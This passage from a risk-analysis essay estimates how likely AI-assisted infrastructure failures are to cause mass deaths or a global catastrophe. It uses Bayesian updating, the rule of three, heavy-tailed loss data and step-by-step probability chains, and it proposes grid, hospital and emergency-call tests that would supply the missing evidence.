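How much past outages should reassure people depends on what they expected. Someone who thinks any large outage could kill thousands should have expected at least one to do so by now. Someone who fears only an attacker who keeps vital systems down for months should take little reassurance from the record, because hardly anyone has tried that.

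### A worked example

Updating an estimate with Bayes' rule means multiplying the probability of each competing view by the probability the evidence would have if that view were true, then scaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose there have been 30 large internet outages, all fairly short, and none killed more than 1,000 people. The example leaves out Tigray and Puerto Rico, where a war and a hurricane were also killing people. Three views start with equal probability:

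| View | Chance that a short outage kills over 1,000 | Chance that a sustained attack on vital services does | Probability of the record | Probability of the view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fragility | 20% | At least 20% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Fragility to sustained attack | 0.1% | 50% | 97% | 49.97% |
| General resilience | 0.1% | 0.1% | 97% | 49.97% |

If general fragility is true, the chance of 30 outages without a large death toll is 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. Even someone who began 90% sure of this view should end up about 1% sure of it. But the record doesn't help distinguish general resilience from fragility to sustained attack, because those views differ only about what a sustained attack would do, and the record doesn't include one. The relative odds someone gives those two views should therefore stay the same.

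One sustained attack that killed fewer than 1,000 people would reduce the probability of fragility to sustained attack from 50% to 33%, and three such attacks would reduce it to 11%. Ukraine has arguably provided some of this evidence, but people who fear sustained attacks would not have expected six hours without power, or eight days without one mobile operator, to kill 1,000 people. Russia's bombing of the grid since 2022 is a better test. Ukraine has kept functioning, which is evidence for general resilience, but it has relied on a lot of equipment and electricity from abroad.

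### What a clean record still allows

If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no events in 30 trials, the 95% upper limit on *p* is about 10%.

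Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. In a peaceful country with good records, somebody would probably notice 1,000 extra deaths in a day. A bigger problem is that the outages were short, just as thirty patients who each took one pill provide little evidence about taking the pill every day for a year.

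The 10% is an upper limit, not a best guess. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. But lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 harmless outages, so anyone who believes the risk is that low has to rely on knowledge of how outages cause harm.

Outages also aren't independent trials. Most of the 30 would have had the same protections, such as working electricity and help from unaffected places. If they fall into groups of *m* with correlation *ρ* within each group, they are worth only about

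*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 30 outages are worth ten, and the upper limit rises to 26%.

The largest events may also be far larger than typical ones. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found that the chance of a data breach exposing at least *V* people's records was proportional to 1/*V*^0.7, so a breach ten times as large is only about five times as rare. Under an exponential distribution with a mean of one million records, a breach of ten million would be about 8,000 times as rare as one of a million.

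Financial losses seem to behave similarly. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and concluded that most categories had an infinite mean. This means the average never stabilizes as more losses are recorded, because a new record loss can always pull it up. Real losses can't be infinite, so the pattern must stop at some size, but past losses don't show what that size is.

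No comparable study of deaths from outages seems to exist, and the result would depend heavily on the exponent. Suppose 1% of outages killed more than 1,000 people, and larger tolls followed the same kind of formula. About one outage in 90,000 would then kill at least 800 million people if the exponent were 0.5, and about one in 80 million if it were 1. Thirty outages with no large death tolls are too few to show which exponent is closer to the truth.

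The records are also sparse. Johansmeyer built his list of 24 costly cyber events from 93 published estimates, and for ten events he found only one figure or several identical ones. He acknowledges that researchers with classified or private data might reach very different conclusions.

Better data on accidents would still be a poor guide to attacks, because attackers choose their targets. They also change their methods when defences improve, so the attacks of the 2010s are not a random sample of those in the 2030s.

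### An estimate, link by link

Counting outages can't settle the question, so this section estimates the probability of each step in the causal chain. The estimates are rough judgements about the next ten years, and each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. They cover only harm that the infrastructure failure causes by itself, and leave out outages that make a pandemic or a war worse.

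| Link | For tens of thousands of deaths | Low to high | For a global catastrophe | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | AI helps cause a serious infrastructure failure | 90–100% | The same | 90–100% |
| Wide spread | About 100 million people lose power | 3–30% | Most of the world's large grids fail together | 0.1–3% |
| Long duration | Power stays off for about a month | 1–30% | Most of the grids stay down for months | 0.5–30% |
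| Loss of vital services | Fallbacks for water, heating or medical care run out | 50–90% | Food and clean water stop reaching most people in the affected countries | 20–80% |
| Deaths | Tens of thousands die | 50–90% | Hunger and disease kill on a mass scale | 10–50% |
| Failure to recover | Not needed | – | Services stay down until a tenth of humanity has died | 20–70% |
| **Whole chain** | | **1 in 15,000 to 7%** | | **1 in 56 million to 0.25%** |

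The low values for spread reflect how many separate targets an attacker would have to hit and how much grids differ. The high values allow for a flaw in equipment that many grids share. For duration, the low values reflect past attacks on grids, after which people restored power within hours. The high values are much larger because an attacker capable of bringing down most of the world's grids could probably also target equipment that takes months to replace.

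Duration affects the result most. Raising it from its low value to its high one multiplies the estimated chance of a global catastrophe by 60, compared with 30 for spread and five or less for any other link. With every other link at its geometric midpoint, the chance rises from about one in 1.2 million to one in 19,000. The true effect is larger, because a longer failure also makes the later links more likely.

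Economic models are sensitive to duration too. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes a model that removes part of an industry's output, passes the shortage on to industries that depend on it, and lets each industry recover at a chosen speed. In the model, an attack on American hospitals costs between $6.2 billion and $62.1 billion, depending mostly on how quickly they recover. The upper figure is the largest loss in any of the six scenarios, but only 0.3% of American GDP. The model may underestimate the cost of some failures. It estimates that a prolonged outage at a major cloud provider would cost at most $1.26 billion, less than a quarter of what CrowdStrike's faulty update reportedly cost large American companies.

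Official British estimates are a partial check on the less severe chain. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power cut as unlikely but catastrophic. An earlier edition put the chance at 1 to 5%, according to The Record, and mentioned a cyberattack as a possible cause. Restoring power could take up to seven days (Professional Security). At the daily death rates of past blackouts in Puerto Rico and Texas, a week without power across Great Britain would kill roughly 5,000 to 9,000 people, which is still fewer than tens of thousands.

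The register also has a scenario in which hackers destroy a water company's control software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports a likelihood of 5 to 25% and up to 200 deaths, although recovery could take several months. The government estimates the likelihood of attacks over two years, so the chance over ten would be higher. The low death toll makes sense if tankers and bottled water can reach people from elsewhere, but the government warns that a shortage lasting weeks or months could overwhelm this help. These estimates are of little use for estimating the risk of a global catastrophe, because the register deliberately excludes highly unlikely extremes.

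The estimated risk falls steeply as severity rises. An AI-related incident that meets the statutory threshold (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage) seems more likely than not within ten years, with a probability of perhaps 50 to 95%. The geometric midpoint of the estimated range is about 1 in 500 for tens of thousands of deaths and about 1 in 150,000 for a global catastrophe.

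But the overall probability can be much higher than the midpoint. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the high estimate being right, and a 90% chance to the midpoint, should put the probability of a global catastrophe at about one in 4,000, and nearly all of that comes from the high estimate. People who disagree about the overall risk therefore mostly disagree about how much weight to give the pessimistic values, and a long history of short accidents gives little reason to dismiss them.

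### Common errors

Multiplying the probabilities of links as if they were independent can greatly understate the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker is highly capable and has a 60% chance of achieving each of three links. Otherwise, the attacker is ordinary and has a 1% chance of achieving each. Averaged over both kinds of attacker, each link has a probability of 6.9%, and multiplying the three gives 0.03%. The actual chance of all three is about 2.2%, or 66 times as high, because an attacker who achieves one link is more likely to achieve the others. Conditional estimates avoid this error only if people actually imagine the earlier links happening before they choose each number.

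A single chain of steps can also miss other ways for a catastrophe to happen. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the same chain of probabilities in every case, because different causes involve different steps, some steps can happen together, and a disaster can start partway along the chain. Evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others.

**Near misses are not proof of safety.** Security software blocked the wiping program at the Polish heating plant in 2025 and would probably block a similar one again. But Maersk recovered its user accounts because of a power cut in Ghana, a lucky coincidence that is unlikely to be repeated. If ten near misses each had an independent 10% chance of becoming a disaster, there would still be a 35% chance that none of them did.

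The cost of a disaster is a poor guide to its death toll, as Hurricane Andrew and the Haiti earthquake showed. In 2023 Lloyd's described a hypothetical attack on the global financial system that would cost $3.5 trillion over five years, but most of that would be lost business, and the figure doesn't show how many people would die.

### Tests that would supply the missing evidence

Realistic tests could provide evidence about long failures before one occurs. The most useful test would be to restart part of a real grid without public phone or internet networks, because the estimate depends most on how long a failure lasts.

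The closest attempts took place on Plum Island, an isolated government site off Long Island. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built a small grid there and had utility staff try to restart it while a team of hackers attacked. *Grid planners put ‘black start’ technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) describes an exercise that assumed parts of the American grid had been down for a month and backup batteries were empty. One of two fictional utilities first restored power by sending workers to flip switches by hand. The teams connected the two utilities but were struggling to synchronise them when CyberScoop visited.

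DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) reports that staff from three utilities and the National Guard ran the new tools themselves in the seventh and last exercise, in October 2020. The tools could detect attacks on the test grid, but DARPA noted that a real utility that lost its control software would have to spend weeks building models of its grid by hand. A prototype program could do this in minutes. The exercises continue as training for utilities, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

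The results are encouraging, but the island's 13,200-volt system was tiny compared with a national transmission network. T&D World points out that utilities have never had to attempt a joint restart in a real emergency without power, phones or the internet.

Larger drills are less realistic. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, simulated a complete blackout in May 2026. *2026 PJM Spring RTO Restoration Drill Summary* (Thomas 2026) reports that about 250 people took part each day, that communication was good, and that a few restart plans needed minor changes. Organisers had checked everyone's phone numbers the day before and used Webex, an online meeting service, to record progress. The drill was therefore good practice only for a blackout in which phones and the internet still work.

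Real conditions have exposed more serious problems. During a storm in December 2022, more than 150 generators that American utilities rely on for a black start had outages, and about 77% ran on natural gas. *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), a study by NERC, the North American grid's reliability body, found that only three of 11 regional coordinators set a minimum for backup fuel. The minimums ranged from 12 to 16 hours of running time, which might not be enough for a slow restart. The grid did not collapse, so the storm didn't show whether the remaining generators could have restarted it. NERC recommends testing whether generators can start on backup fuel, in extreme cold where possible.

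Hospitals could practise working without their networks for several days instead of a few hours. Deaths would be a poor measure of such drills. Researchers would need about 4,000 patients in each of two groups to detect a rise in deaths as large as the one Neprash and colleagues found during ransomware attacks, and a hospital should stop any drill that is killing people. Delays in test results, medicines and operations would show a problem much sooner.

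Phone companies could test emergency calls more easily by switching off one network's emergency route in a small area and dialling a test number from many kinds of phone. Optus's failure was an accidental test of this kind, and only 66 callers got through on another network. If 300 phones all connected in a planned test, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1%, at least for similar phones in similar conditions.

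National exercises could show whether these separate plans work together. Electricity companies and government agencies held the latest large exercise in North America, GridEx VIII, in November 2025. Exercises would be more informative if they also measured how long each service could continue.

| Test | Result that would lower the estimate | Result that would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a grid section without public networks | Most attempts succeed within three days, even under attack | Restarts take weeks, or crews need public phones |
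| Hospital without its network for three days | Delays stay short and stable | Delays keep growing, or staff run out of workable substitutes |
| Emergency calls with one network off | Nearly all phones connect within seconds | Many phones fail, or take so long that callers would give up |
| National exercise with power and communications down for a month | Water and food keep reaching most people | Several services stop because they all rely on the same fuel, staff or supplier |

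The hospital and phone tests matter mainly for disasters that kill thousands or tens of thousands. For a global catastrophe, the important results are how quickly grids restart and whether food and water keep moving in the meantime.

A few grid tests could be much more informative than 30 accidental outages. Suppose a realistic restart test has a 90% chance of success if grids are resilient and a 40% chance if they are fragile. Starting from even odds, five independent successes would make resilience about 58 times as likely as fragility, while a failure on the first attempt would make fragility six times as likely. The choice of utilities to test would matter, because those that volunteer for an announced test are probably better prepared than the rest.
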